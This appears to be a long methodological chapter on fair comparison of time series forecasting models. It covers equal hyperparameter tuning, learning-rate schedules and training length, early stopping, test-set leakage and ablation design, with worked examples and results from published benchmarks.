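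Tuning done while a researcher is still designing the model is the hardest to report. A researcher may try 30 versions of a new layer, compare their errors on the benchmark and write up the one that works. The final search may then use only 20 trials, the same as for each baseline. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, call this "off the books" tuning and consider it nearly impossible to quantify. They think it does no harm if the result also works on new problems, so they recommend testing on problems not used in the design.

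Researchers can tune models unequally without acting in bad faith. *TSPP* (2023), which presents a benchmarking tool for forecasting, points out that researchers have little incentive to reproduce other people's results in their own set-up. Dahl and colleagues say that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results.

### One configuration for every model

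The simplest remedy is to give every model the same hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size and width. This takes one training run per model and dataset, and there is no search that could go unreported. It also suits tests of a single component, where most of the network stays the same.

Between different networks, however, a shared learning rate is not neutral. Take a model with a single weight w and the loss J = ½kw², where k measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is kw, so each step of gradient descent gives

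w ← (1 − αk) · w

Suppose each model has a single weight w, trained by gradient descent on the loss kw²/2. The weight reaches its best value, zero, fastest when the learning rate α is near 1/k, and it diverges when α is above 2/k. If one model has k = 1 and another has k = 100, then at α = 0.001 the first still has 37% of its initial error in w after 1,000 steps, while the second has almost none. At α = 0.1, the first converges quickly and the second diverges, because each step multiplies its w by −9. The choice of a shared learning rate therefore determines which of these two models does better.

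Training algorithms such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four training algorithms on eight workloads, where a workload is a network with its dataset and task. For each algorithm, they looked for the one configuration that did least badly in its worst case:

D = min over h of max over w of |e(h, w) − e*(w)| / e*(w)

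where e(h, w) is the validation result of configuration h on workload w, and e*(w) is the best result any of the 100 achieved there. D was 16.9% for the best of the four algorithms, 19.5% for AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and 23.9% for the worst. So every shared configuration was at least 16.9% worse on some workload than settings chosen for that workload. Each e*(w) is the best of 100 single runs and includes some luck, which probably makes these figures a little too high.

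In forecasting, model rankings can change depending on whether hyperparameters are shared or searched. *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) reports the MSE, averaged over datasets, of the three best models in the Time Series Library's benchmark under both shared and searched settings.

| Model | Shared settings | Searched settings |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 |
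| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 |

The order reverses completely. PatchTST gains 0.068 from the search and iTransformer only 0.025. The benchmark's paper does not describe the search in detail, and some of the change may come from longer lookback windows.

### Equal search budgets

*TSPP* recommends instead putting all models into one program and giving each the same search. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) does this on ETTh1, Weather and Electricity, with code built on the Time Series Library. If two models' errors vary equally between configurations, cₙ · s is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. A model that is more sensitive to its settings gains more from the search, but a user with the same search budget would gain as much.

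Two models can get the same number of tuning trials and still be tuned unequally, because the researcher also chooses the hyperparameter ranges to search. Dahl and colleagues compared two search spaces for AdamW, one of which lay entirely inside the other.

| Search space | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Broad | 0.000005 to 0.02 | 0.000005 to 2 |

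The broad space also varied a third setting that the narrow one kept fixed. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better validation results on all eight workloads. On the image dataset ImageNet, a convolutional network had a median error of 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one, and a Transformer had 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one.

The ranges explain why. Both searches sampled on a logarithmic scale, so a trial from the broad space has a 39% chance of landing in the narrow range for learning rate and a 25% chance for weight decay. Only about 10% of trials from the broad space, or two in 20, land in both narrow ranges. A researcher who knows the proposed model well and the baseline poorly will tend to give the proposed model a narrow range in the right place and the baseline a broad one, so the baseline gets fewer useful trials even though both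 models get 20.

The search method also matters. Random search picks each configuration independently, while a program such as Optuna can use earlier results to choose the next one. In the *TSGym* (2025) experiments, which searched over combinations of forecasting components, Optuna beat random search's best result in fewer than 100 trials, while random search had used 1.5 to 5 times as many. Tuning is therefore unequal if one model gets 40 guided trials and another gets 40 random ones.

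Networks also differ greatly in how long they take to tune and evaluate. *Few-Shot Learning for Industrial Time Series* (2025) classified recordings from a screw-fastening process with two small convolutional networks and with Moment, a large pretrained model. For the small networks, 100 trials and the final evaluation took less than a day. One way of adapting Moment took about four days for 100 trials and up to two more for the evaluation. Its final evaluation used 15 training runs, compared with up to 50 for the small networks.

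If Moment had been limited to one day of search, it would have had about 25 trials. By the formula above, its best result would then be 0.54 standard deviations worse than with 100 trials, or 0.005 worse if s = 0.01. Equal trials show what each model can do when compute is not a constraint, but equal time is the better rule for someone who has to pay for the search. On small datasets, a researcher can often run equal trials and also report the hours, so that readers can see how long the slower model's search took.

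### The authors' settings

Many papers instead run each baseline at the settings its authors published. *ReNF* (2025) reproduced all its baselines with their official code and "optimal configurations", and searched only the lookback window, over 336, 512 and 720 steps, for every model. Using published settings takes little compute, draws on the baseline authors' knowledge of their own method, and makes it hard for them to object to the result.

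Published settings come from searches of unknown size, and some may reflect earlier test results. They also exist only for the datasets and conditions of the original paper. A learning rate chosen for 96 input steps may not suit 512, and a method from 2017 has no published settings for ETT. A paper that uses published settings for its baselines usually compares a new model whose settings were just chosen for this benchmark with baselines whose settings were chosen years ago for a slightly different one.

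The BasicTS+ benchmark covers 28 forecasting models. According to Brigato and colleagues, its developers started from the public settings and then tuned the learning rate and batch size until each model did at least as well as in its original paper. This protects against broken baselines, but the tuning stops at the published level, which can be low, as the 2021 image study shows.

A better approach is to give every model an equal search and start the baseline's search from its published settings. The baseline then cannot end with a worse validation error than those settings give, and it can still improve if they do not suit the new conditions.

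### Brigato and colleagues' comparison

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, applied the same hyperparameter search to eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks. The 2025 preprint, *Position*, covered a little over 3,500 networks and five models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (a Transformer that applies attention both between segments and between series).

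The datasets include the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. The other seven are larger and cover subjects such as brain recordings, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts. The preprint lists the exact values searched.

| Hyperparameter | Values | Limit for TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | 96, 192, 336, 720 | None |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | None |
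| Layers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Width | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 128 |

The preprint's main text gives slightly different ranges, with input lengths up to 512 and learning rates up to 0.1. TimeMixer had a smaller search space because its larger versions needed too much memory. Brigato and colleagues think the smaller space made little difference, since the best settings in TimeMixer's own paper were all within it.

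Each search ran 40 Optuna trials and stopped unpromising ones early. The batch size was 8 and training lasted at most 15 epochs, with a patience of 3. The researchers kept the configuration with the lowest validation loss and trained it with three seeds.

Forty trials cover a larger share of the search space for some models than for others. Most of the networks have 384 possible hyperparameter combinations, and TimeMixer has 192. DLinear has no depth or width to tune, so only 16 of its combinations differ and 40 trials are enough to try them all, which if anything favours DLinear.

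The table shows the preprint's average ranks over the 14 datasets and how often each model had the lowest MSE after averaging over seeds and horizons.

| Model | Average rank, MSE | Average rank, MAE | Datasets with lowest MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3 |
| PatchTST | 2.93 | 3.14 | 3 |
| iTransformer | 2.93 | 2.86 | 2 |
| TimeMixer | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2 |
| TimeXer | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3 |

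DLinear and TimeMixer tie on the remaining dataset. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, and the average ranks here are very close to that. The last column uses a corrected value of 0.156 for TimeMixer's error on Electricity. The preprint's main table lists 0.162, repeating TimeMixer's ETTm2 error, but another of its tables gives 0.156, and only that value is consistent with the published ranks.

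The models' own papers reported much clearer wins. PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5% of its comparisons. TimeMixer had it in 93.8% with shared settings and in 81.2% after a hyperparameter search for every model. Those papers used other baselines and fewer datasets, so unequal tuning is not the only possible reason for the difference. Brigato and colleagues conclude in the final version that slight changes to the set-up or the metrics are enough to undermine the belief that each new model advances the state of the art. The preprint's significance tests showed no overall winner either.

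No model was consistently best across datasets, but the models can differ widely on a single dataset. On MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, iTransformer's MSE was 1.69 and the next best was 3.65.

Tuning reduced DLinear's MSE on Weather at horizon 96 by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. The search included input length, and a longer window probably accounts for much of the gain. The tuned iTransformer, at 0.164, leads the tuned DLinear by only 0.004, but it would lead an untuned DLinear by 0.034. PatchTST, at 0.146, is well ahead of DLinear either way, so equal tuning does not remove every difference between models.

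Copying each model's best published result can be just as misleading. Averaged over the four ETT datasets, the MSE in the original papers was 0.383 for iTransformer and 0.333 for TimeMixer. After the common search, Brigato and colleagues got 0.344 for iTransformer and 0.349 for TimeMixer. The search allowed longer windows, which probably helped iTransformer, whose paper used 96 steps. TimeMixer did worse than in its own paper, so the search may not have found its best settings.

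The search also evidently picked a configuration for TimeMixer that does not train reliably on Exchange at horizon 336. The best seed had an MSE of 1.58, but the average over three seeds was 134,815 because training failed at least once. Repeating the search for some of the models and datasets gave similar final errors, with a few exceptions, such as PatchTST on a Beijing air quality dataset. All models also shared a fixed batch size and a limit of 15 epochs, which may suit some better than others. Brigato and colleagues accept that their results may not be optimal for every model, but argue that this supports their point, since small changes in the set-up can alter the ranking.

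### Tuning as part of the method

If the result depends on the search, a network's name alone does not identify what a researcher has tested. Dahl and colleagues argued this in 2023 about training algorithms. In their view, an algorithm with unset hyperparameters is only a template, and a researcher can run it only after fixing the values or a procedure for choosing them. They therefore count the tuning protocol, including the search space, as part of the algorithm. The same algorithm with two protocols is effectively two methods, and comparing them is fair only if both searches had the same goal. For forecasting, this would mean choosing every model's settings by the same validation metric.

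The argument also applies to forecasting networks. Suppose model A has a mean MSE of 0.420 across configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and model B has a mean of 0.425, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one random configuration each, A is better by 0.005 on average. With 20 each, B is better, at 0.388 against 0.401. Both results are correct, so the better choice depends on how many configurations the user can try.

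Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that their view faces a difficulty, because the best protocol depends on the budget and developers cannot give instructions for every budget. They suggest that guidance for even a few budgets would help a lot.

If the search was random and the program saved every trial, a researcher can also show the result for many tuning budgets without more training. To compare the two search spaces, Dahl and colleagues drew random groups of 20 from 100 finished trials, took the trial with the best validation result in each group, and reported the median over 1,000 groups. A researcher comparing forecasting models would also choose each group's best trial by validation error alone, then record its test error. Repeating this for groups of 1, 5, 20 and 50 gives a curve for each model. The curves will show whether the proposed model leads only when it has 50 trials and the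 baseline has one.

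## Optimiser settings, epoch budgets and stopping

Papers often state that every model trained for the same number of epochs. This fixes the number of passes over the training data, but how much each model's weights change also depends on the batch size, the learning rate, the learning-rate schedule and when training stops.

### From epochs to updates

Training updates the weights once per batch, so the number of updates per epoch is the number of training windows divided by the batch size. With a lookback window and a horizon of 96 steps each, ETTh1 has 8,640 − 96 − 96 + 1 = 8,449 training windows. A model trained with a batch size of 32 therefore gets about 264 updates per epoch, or about 2,640 in ten epochs, while one trained with a batch size of 8 gets about 1,056 per epoch, or about 10,560 in ten.

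A higher learning rate can partly make up for the fewer updates per epoch that come with a larger batch. A gradient averaged over 32 windows is less noisy than one averaged over 8, so larger steps are usually safe. In plain gradient descent, four steps at rate α go about as far as one step at rate 4α. Adam rescales its steps, so the right adjustment is less clear and the researcher has to search for it. If a researcher halves one model's batch size because of memory limits but keeps the same learning rate and number of epochs, that model also trains for longer, because it takes twice as many steps.

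An example command in the documentation of TFB, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, runs DLinear on ILI with a batch size of 16 and PatchTST with 32. With the command's input length of 104 weeks, ILI has only 549 training windows, so DLinear gets about 34 updates per epoch and PatchTST about 17. These settings may well suit both models, but reporting only that each trained for ten epochs would hide the fact that DLinear got about twice as many updates.

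Some programs set the length of training in updates rather than epochs. Nixtla's *TimesNet*, a documentation page for the company's forecasting library NeuralForecast, gives a default of 1,000 updates, with a validation check every 100 and early stopping switched off. The default batch size is 32, as in much other forecasting code, but in NeuralForecast this is the number of series, and a separate setting controls the number of windows. Copying the batch size from one program to the other would therefore not reproduce the training.

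### The schedule that halves the learning rate

The *Time Series Library (TSLib)* keeps its learning-rate schedules and early-stopping routine in one tools file. The default schedule comes from Informer's code. At the end of epoch e, it sets the learning rate to α₀ · 0.5^(e−1), where α₀ is the initial rate. The first two epochs therefore run at α₀, and each later epoch runs at half the rate of the one before.

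To see what this does to training length, take again a single weight w with the loss ½kw². Gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − αk) at each update, so for small steps

w(end) / w(start) ≈ exp(−k · Σα)

where the sum runs over the learning rates of all updates. Dividing the sum by α₀ gives the number of full-rate updates, meaning how many updates at the initial rate would have the same effect. The table shows this number for ETTh1 under three schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly to zero over the whole run, so its average rate is half the initial one.

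| Schedule | Epochs | Batch size 32 | Batch size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 2,640 | 10,560 |
| Constant | 100 | 26,400 | 105,600 |
| Cosine | 10 | 1,320 | 5,280 |
| Cosine | 100 | 13,200 | 52,800 |
| Halving | 10 | 791 | 3,164 |
| Halving | 100 | 792 | 3,168 |

When the learning rate halves every epoch, all the updates after the tenth epoch add up to about one update at the initial rate, for a batch size of 32, however long training continues. A researcher who suspects that a baseline is undertrained and raises its limit from 10 epochs to 100 without changing the schedule will see almost no difference, and may wrongly conclude that the baseline had converged.

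Adam normally changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update. With halving, a batch size of 32 and an initial rate of 0.0001, a weight in an ETTh1 model can therefore move at most about 792 × 0.0001 = 0.08 from its initial value. On ILI, with 17 updates per epoch, the limit is about 0.005. For comparison, PyTorch, the usual software for these networks, starts the weights of a linear layer with 104 inputs at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. A large network may still learn enough, because small changes to many weights can alter a forecast substantially. A linear model has fewer weights to change, which is probably one reason the TFB command gives DLinear a learning rate of 0.01.

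Under this schedule, the initial learning rate therefore sets both the step size and the total amount of training, so a network that needs many small steps cannot get them.

This matters for the 2025 preprint by Brigato and colleagues, which compared tuned models trained with Adam and the library's default decaying schedule. If the decay was the halving described above, the 15-epoch limit had little effect, since nearly all the training was over by then. The schedule was the tighter constraint, and it was the same for every model. Searching over the learning rate indirectly tuned each model's training length. The search could also drop a poor configuration after three epochs, but with halving, 83% of the full-rate updates come in those epochs.

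The *MSAR* experiments do not isolate the effect of training length. iTransformer improved after the search, but its epoch limit was also higher, so longer training may account for part of the improvement.

### When the optimiser decides the architecture's result

The best evidence that training settings can determine whether an architectural change helps or hurts comes from outside time series. Dahl and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and changed only the stride in the last block of layers, from two to one. They chose the learning rate separately for each training algorithm and measured the test error.

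| Training algorithm | Original network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov (gradient descent with momentum) | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warm-up | 3.80% | 3.78% |

With Nesterov alone, the change nearly doubles the error. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 updates, removes this difference. The change had raised the steepest curvature of the loss at the start of training from 32 to 1,052. In plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by this curvature, so it would fall by a factor of 33. The changed network was unstable with large steps early in training, but was no worse after that. In another experiment, extra normalisation layers made a 200-layer network untrainable with Nesterov at every learning rate tried. Limiting the size of the gradients brought the error back to 20.9%, the same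 as without the extra layers.

They also compared two positions for the normalisation layers in a translation Transformer, with 100 trials for each combination of position and training algorithm. The better position raised BLEU (a translation score where higher is better) by 0.26 points with Shampoo, 0.52 with AdamW and 2.97 with Nesterov. The measured effect of this architectural change therefore varied more than tenfold with the training algorithm.

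Effects this large are probably uncommon on ETT, because most forecasting networks train with Adam or a close variant, which was the less sensitive choice in these experiments. But a paper that proposes a new layer may also add warm-up or a new schedule to help that layer train well, and the baselines should then have the same option. Dahl and colleagues mention a well-known image network that was presented in 2019 as an advance in architecture, but whose gains later work traced largely to a better training procedure.

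### Equal epochs, updates, time or convergence

There are several ways to equalise training length, and each answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question answered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Which model learns most from the same number of passes through the data? | The answer depends on batch size and schedule |
| Updates | Which model learns most from the same number of weight changes? | A larger batch uses more data per update |
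| Computing time | Which model should someone with a fixed amount of time train? | The answer depends on hardware and on how well the code is written |
| Convergence | Which model has the lowest error when training time is no constraint? | The researcher needs a rule for when training is complete |

Models are usually trained for the same number of epochs, but this is probably the least informative comparison unless they also share a batch size and schedule and the limit is long enough for every model. An engineer would naturally give each model the same training time instead. If a proposed model takes 1.67 times as long as its baselines, as MSAR does, each baseline could train for 67% more epochs in the same time.

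For a claim about architecture on a small dataset, training to convergence seems the best choice, because the runs take little compute and it removes the concern that one model merely learns faster. Convergence here means that the validation error no longer improves under a learning-rate schedule long enough to allow improvement. Training error is not a suitable criterion, since a large network would overfit long before its training error stopped falling. One simple check is to retrain with double the budget and a schedule stretched to match. If any model's validation error falls by more than it varies between seeds, the first budget was too short for that model.

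The learning-rate schedule has to be stretched to fit the epoch budget because a long run stopped early follows a different schedule from a planned short run. Ten epochs into a 100-epoch cosine schedule, the learning rate is still at 98% of its initial value, whereas a ten-epoch schedule has finished decaying. Dahl and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet with planned budgets of 186,666 and 233,333 updates. Their search gave the same hyperparameters for both budgets, and they retrained each with 20 seeds. The longer run seemed slower to learn purely because its learning rate fell more slowly, so a comparison partway through would have misleadingly favoured the shorter run. The longer run finished with a median error of 22.6%, against 22.7% for the shorter one.

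In another example from the same paper, two runs of one network ended with validation errors of 24.0% and 24.4%, but their curves crossed several times during training, even when each curve showed only the best error so far. Which run is ahead depends on when training ends, so a limit chosen after looking at the curves is another setting tuned in favour of one method.

### The 2018 dropout experiment

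*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) provides the clearest case of an undertrained baseline. It examined Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each prediction and uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. Newer methods had reportedly beaten it on a standard group of small regression datasets.

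Researchers had run this experiment both with 40 epochs of training and with training to convergence. The 40-epoch limit was used because the original purpose was partly to compare speed. The paper on VMG, a newer method, compared its own converged networks with the 40-epoch results for dropout. Two later methods, HS-BNN and PBP-MV, were compared only with VMG, so the mistake carried over to their comparisons.

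Mukhoti and his co-authors retrained the dropout networks, which had a single hidden layer, for 4,000 epochs. They then repeated this with the dropout rate and a noise setting chosen on a validation set. The table shows the root mean squared error on five of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and tuned | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
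| Energy Efficiency | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Concrete Strength | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Boston Housing | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.11 |
| Protein Structure | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |

In the 40-epoch results, VMG beats dropout on seven of the nine datasets. After longer training and tuning, VMG is ahead on two, dropout is ahead on four, and they tie to two decimal places on the other three. Nearly all of the improvement on Yacht comes from the extra epochs, while about half of the improvement on Energy Efficiency comes from tuning. Yacht has 308 examples, so 40 epochs at a batch size of 32 would give at most 400 updates.

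The experiment shows that most of VMG's apparent advantage came from the training length, and that an unequal condition can spread when papers copy earlier results. It does not show that dropout, the older method, won overall, though it is sometimes remembered that way. PBP-MV and tuned dropout each win on four datasets, and several of dropout's leads are smaller than the standard errors, such as 4.82 ± 0.16 against 4.89 ± 0.12 on Concrete. Mukhoti and colleagues write that, where dropout does not lead, it is second only to PBP-MV, but in their table VMG is also ahead of dropout on Boston and Protein.

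### Stopping on validation error

Early stopping adapts training length to each model, but patience is set in epochs, so the number of updates it allows without improvement depends on the batch size and the dataset. The usual patience of three epochs is 792 updates on ETTh1 at a batch size of 32, 3,168 at a batch size of 8, and about 50 on ILI. A model that improves in bursts may get past a plateau at one batch size but be stopped during it at another.

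The learning-rate schedule also affects early stopping. In code derived from Informer's, the minimum improvement defaults to zero, so any decrease in validation error resets the patience counter. Under the halving schedule, a model can keep making tiny improvements as its steps shrink until it reaches the epoch limit, so a run that reaches the limit is not necessarily undertrained. Under a long cosine schedule, training can stop too early, because the validation error fluctuates while the learning rate is high and three epochs can pass without a new best before the low-rate phase that would have reduced the error.

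Validation error can rise and then fall again as training continues, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) connects it with undertrained models. When this happens, early stopping with a short patience ends training at the first dip. On small datasets, an easy way to check whether this affects a comparison is to train each model once without early stopping and look at the full validation curve.

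A fair set-up uses the same validation metric for every model and restores each model's weights from its best validation epoch, not its last. The early-stopping patience should be long enough that training does not stop during the noisy part of the schedule. It is easy to report the patience in updates as well as epochs.

### Classification without a validation set

The UCR datasets come with a training set and a test set but no validation set, and many training sets are too small to divide. DiatomSizeReduction has 16 training series in four classes. If three series were held out for validation, the validation accuracy could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

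Many researchers therefore keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest training loss. This does not leak test data, but the lowest loss tends to come near the end of the run, so the epoch limit effectively determines when training stops. The usual classification loss, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define in their review, is −log p for each series, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss keeps falling after the network classifies every training series correctly. For example, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing any prediction.

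The same epoch limit allows very different numbers of updates across the archive. At a batch size of 16, one epoch is a single update on DiatomSizeReduction and 558 updates on ElectricDevices. A limit that suits one is likely to be far too low or far too high for the other, so a proposed model whose limit was adjusted for each dataset has an advantage over baselines that use one limit for all datasets.

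A better method is cross-validation within the training set. The researcher trains on most of the series, records the validation loss on the rest, repeats this for several splits and averages the loss curves. The researcher then trains the final model on the whole training set for the number of updates at which the average loss was lowest. With 16 series this estimate will still be rough, but at least it will be equally rough for every model.

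### Reporting the best test epoch

The worst option is to compute the test error after every epoch and report the lowest. This is leakage, just as choosing configurations by test error would be, and it helps some models more than others.

Suppose two networks have stopped improving, and the test MSE of each fluctuates around 0.420 from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for the first and 0.008 for the second. If a paper reports each network's lowest test MSE over ten epochs, and the epochs are independent, the reported value will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.417 for the first network and 0.408 for the second. The second network appears better by 0.009, although a user who stopped at a random epoch would do equally well on average with either. Neighbouring epochs are not independent, so the bias is smaller for the same number of epochs,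 but longer training gives more chances of a low value.

High learning rates, small batches and constant schedules all make curves noisier. Under the halving schedule, a model barely changes after the tenth epoch, so later epochs are unlikely to give it a much better score by chance. If the proposed model trains at a constant rate while the baselines keep the library's default halving schedule, reporting each model's best test epoch favours the proposed model, even though the same rule applies to all.

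Reporting the best test accuracy across epochs can more easily inflate classification results, because networks often train for hundreds or thousands of epochs and some test sets are tiny. On Beef, which has 30 test series, a network that usually classifies 24 correctly but occasionally 26 has a typical accuracy of 80% and a best-epoch accuracy of 86.7%.

Papers can use test scores to choose which point in training to report without saying so, which makes it hard to count how many do. Even careful work can be ambiguous. In their comparison of normalisation positions, Dahl and colleagues took the best BLEU score from each trial, and their table gives test scores. They do not mention using a validation score to choose the point in training. If they used the test scores, the results are somewhat too high, probably most of all for the least stable runs.

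A paper's code is more informative than its text about which error selected the weights. The Time Series Library's training loop prints the test error after every epoch but uses the validation error to decide which weights to keep. Results from the unmodified loop are therefore free of bias from selecting on test error, unless the researcher chose the number of epochs by reading the printed test errors. In modified code, readers can find the line that saves the weights and check which error triggers it. Authors can make the selection clear by publishing the validation and test error curves for every model and marking the epoch that the validation error selected.

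## Ablations under the same conditions

An ablation is one of the easier comparisons to keep fair, because the full and reduced networks normally run in the same program, with the same data, inputs and test windows. They usually share hyperparameters too, but this can disadvantage the reduced network, because the researcher chose them for the full one.

### Retuning the reduced network

Let F(h) be the full network's validation error with hyperparameters h, and R(h) the reduced network's. Let f be the best settings for the full network and r the best for the reduced one. If the reduced network inherits the full network's settings, the measured effect of the component is

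R(f) − F(f) = [R(r) − F(f)] + [R(f) − R(r)]

The first bracket is the component's effect when each network uses its own best settings. The second is how much the reduced network would improve with its own search, and it cannot be negative. On validation error, inherited settings can therefore overstate a component's usefulness but not understate it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the full network has an error of 0.400, and the reduced one has 0.412 with inherited settings and 0.403 after its own search. The component then appears to lower the error by 0.012, but 0.009 of that comes from tuning only the full network.

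If the inherited settings were no better than a random draw for the reduced network, it would miss the full gain from a search, which was 0.019 in the earlier example with 20 configurations. The actual loss is probably smaller, because many settings that work well for one version of a network usually work well for the other. The loss should be largest when the removed component changes how the network trains, as a normalisation layer does.

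Keeping the settings is still a sensible first step, since it takes only one run. If removing a component does not raise the error under those settings, retuning can only strengthen the evidence that the component is unnecessary. If the error does rise, the researcher should give the reduced network the same search as the full one. With five components and 20 trials each, this takes 100 extra runs per dataset and horizon, which is feasible on ETT.

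*AWARE, Beyond Sentence Boundaries* (2025), which proposes a text classifier for essays, tuned each reduced version of its model separately with the same resources. The full model combined a tuned encoder with settings found for one of the reduced versions. A gain from the full model would therefore be more convincing than in the usual ablation, where the reduced versions inherit the full model's settings.

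### Deleting or replacing a component

Deleting a component also removes its weights and often makes the network shallower, so error may rise only because the network is now too small. Replacing the component with a simple layer of similar size tests whether its particular design matters. For example, an attention layer of width d has about 4d² weights, and a two-layer feedforward block with hidden width m has about 2dm, so setting m = 2d makes them equal, at 65,536 weights each when d = 128. Matching sizes matters mainly when the full network has lower error. If a smaller network without the component does just as well, lack of capacity cannot explain the result.

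A finer test keeps the layer and changes only what it computes. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) replaced the attention weights of a forecasting Transformer with either the identity matrix, so that each position used only its own content, or a mean matrix, which averaged all positions equally. On ETTh1, the MSE was 0.559 with learned attention, 0.521 with the mean matrix and 0.459 with the identity. The learned version varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.069), so poor training may explain part of its higher error. On ETTm2, where training was stable, the identity still had a slightly lower MSE than learned attention, 0.369 against 0.377.

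A component can help on one dataset and hurt on another. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) found that local processing, which combines neighbouring time steps, was critical on Traffic, but that removing it lowered the median-forecast loss on Electricity.

An ablation study can also easily leave the most important component untested. *AbGen* (2025) evaluates ablation plans written by language models. In one plan, every variant included the same core component. The equivalent in forecasting would be to ablate three additions to PatchTST but keep its normalisation and segments in every version.

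### Components that work only together

Researchers can, one at a time, remove components from the full network or add them to a plain network. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. The MSEs in this table are invented.

| Invented MSE | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| With attention | 0.419 | 0.400 |

Starting from the plain network, attention lowers the error by 0.001 and normalisation raises it by 0.001, so neither seems worth having. Starting from the full network, removing attention costs 0.021 and removing normalisation costs 0.019. These add up to 0.040, although the two components together improve the plain network by only 0.020. The interaction is

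I = (0.419 + 0.421) − (0.420 + 0.400) = 0.020

so the whole gain comes from the combination. A paper that listed only the two removals would credit the same improvement twice.

Components can also substitute for each other. If the network scored 0.401 with either component alone, removing one from the full network would worsen the score by only 0.001. Each would then look useless, even though removing both would worsen the score by 0.020.

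Testing every combination of k components requires 2ᵏ networks, or 32 for five components. A smaller design needs only 12: the plain network, the full network, the plain network with each component added alone, and the full network with each component removed alone. If a component's effect differs clearly between addition and removal, it interacts with at least one other component, and the researcher can then test the likely pairs.

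### Attention across series in iTransformer

Moretti and colleagues replaced iTransformer's attention between series with a feedforward layer, so that the network forecast each series from its own past. The table shows the MSE with 96 steps of input and output.

| Dataset | Attention across series | Feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| Weather | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Traffic | 0.393 | 0.390 |
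| Solar | 0.208 | 0.194 |

The difference is large only on Solar, where it favours the feedforward layer. Moretti and colleagues repeated the test with windows of 96, 336 and 720 steps and four horizons. Across the 48 combinations of dataset, window and horizon, the feedforward version had the lower MSE in 35, attention in 10, and they tied in three. Attention had the lower MSE on Electricity at horizon 720 with all three windows, by 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, so it may have some use there.

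The paper reports tuning the models for each window length but does not say whether the feedforward version was tuned separately. If that version used iTransformer's settings, the comparison would have favoured attention, so the main result holds either way.

*RAM* (2024) made a similar replacement and got a different result on the larger datasets. Accuracy improved on ETT, but at horizon 96 it fell by more than 10% on Traffic and Electricity. An interaction could explain the disagreement. Moretti and colleagues gave both versions calendar covariates and series-specific parameters, which may supply some of the information that attention would otherwise get from other series. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a two-by-two experiment like the one above would be enough.

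### Testing modules in many networks

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TIMERECIPE*, built a benchmark that treats a forecasting network as a set of interchangeable modules:

- normalisation of each window, on or off
- separation into trend and remainder, on or off
- processing along time or across series
- one of five ways of representing the input, such as single time steps, segments or whole series
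- a feedforward, recurrent or Transformer core.

One of the five representations, the frequency-based one, works only with a feedforward core, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × (4 × 3 + 1) = 104 combinations. Each on-off module can be tested in 52 pairs of networks that differ only in that module. Its average effect over those pairs depends much less on one particular design than the result of an ordinary ablation does. *TSGym* has 16 design dimensions and nearly eight million combinations, so researchers can run only a sample of them.

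Zhao and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments, averaged the results over four seeds, and found no module that was best everywhere. The best networks on ETT often combined segments with a feedforward or recurrent core, while the best on Electricity combined whole-series representations with a Transformer. Normalising each window helped on many of the standard long-term datasets but hurt on the PEMS traffic data.

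Their headline result is less informative. In 92 of 102 forecasting scenarios, some combination beat the best existing model in the benchmark, with an average error reduction of 5.4%. But the paper's examples of existing models make up only six of the 104 combinations. If all 104 were equally good, one of the other 98 would come first by chance in about 96 of the 102 scenarios. The 5.4% figure has the same problem, because it compares the best of about a hundred networks with the best of a few, chosen after the results were known.

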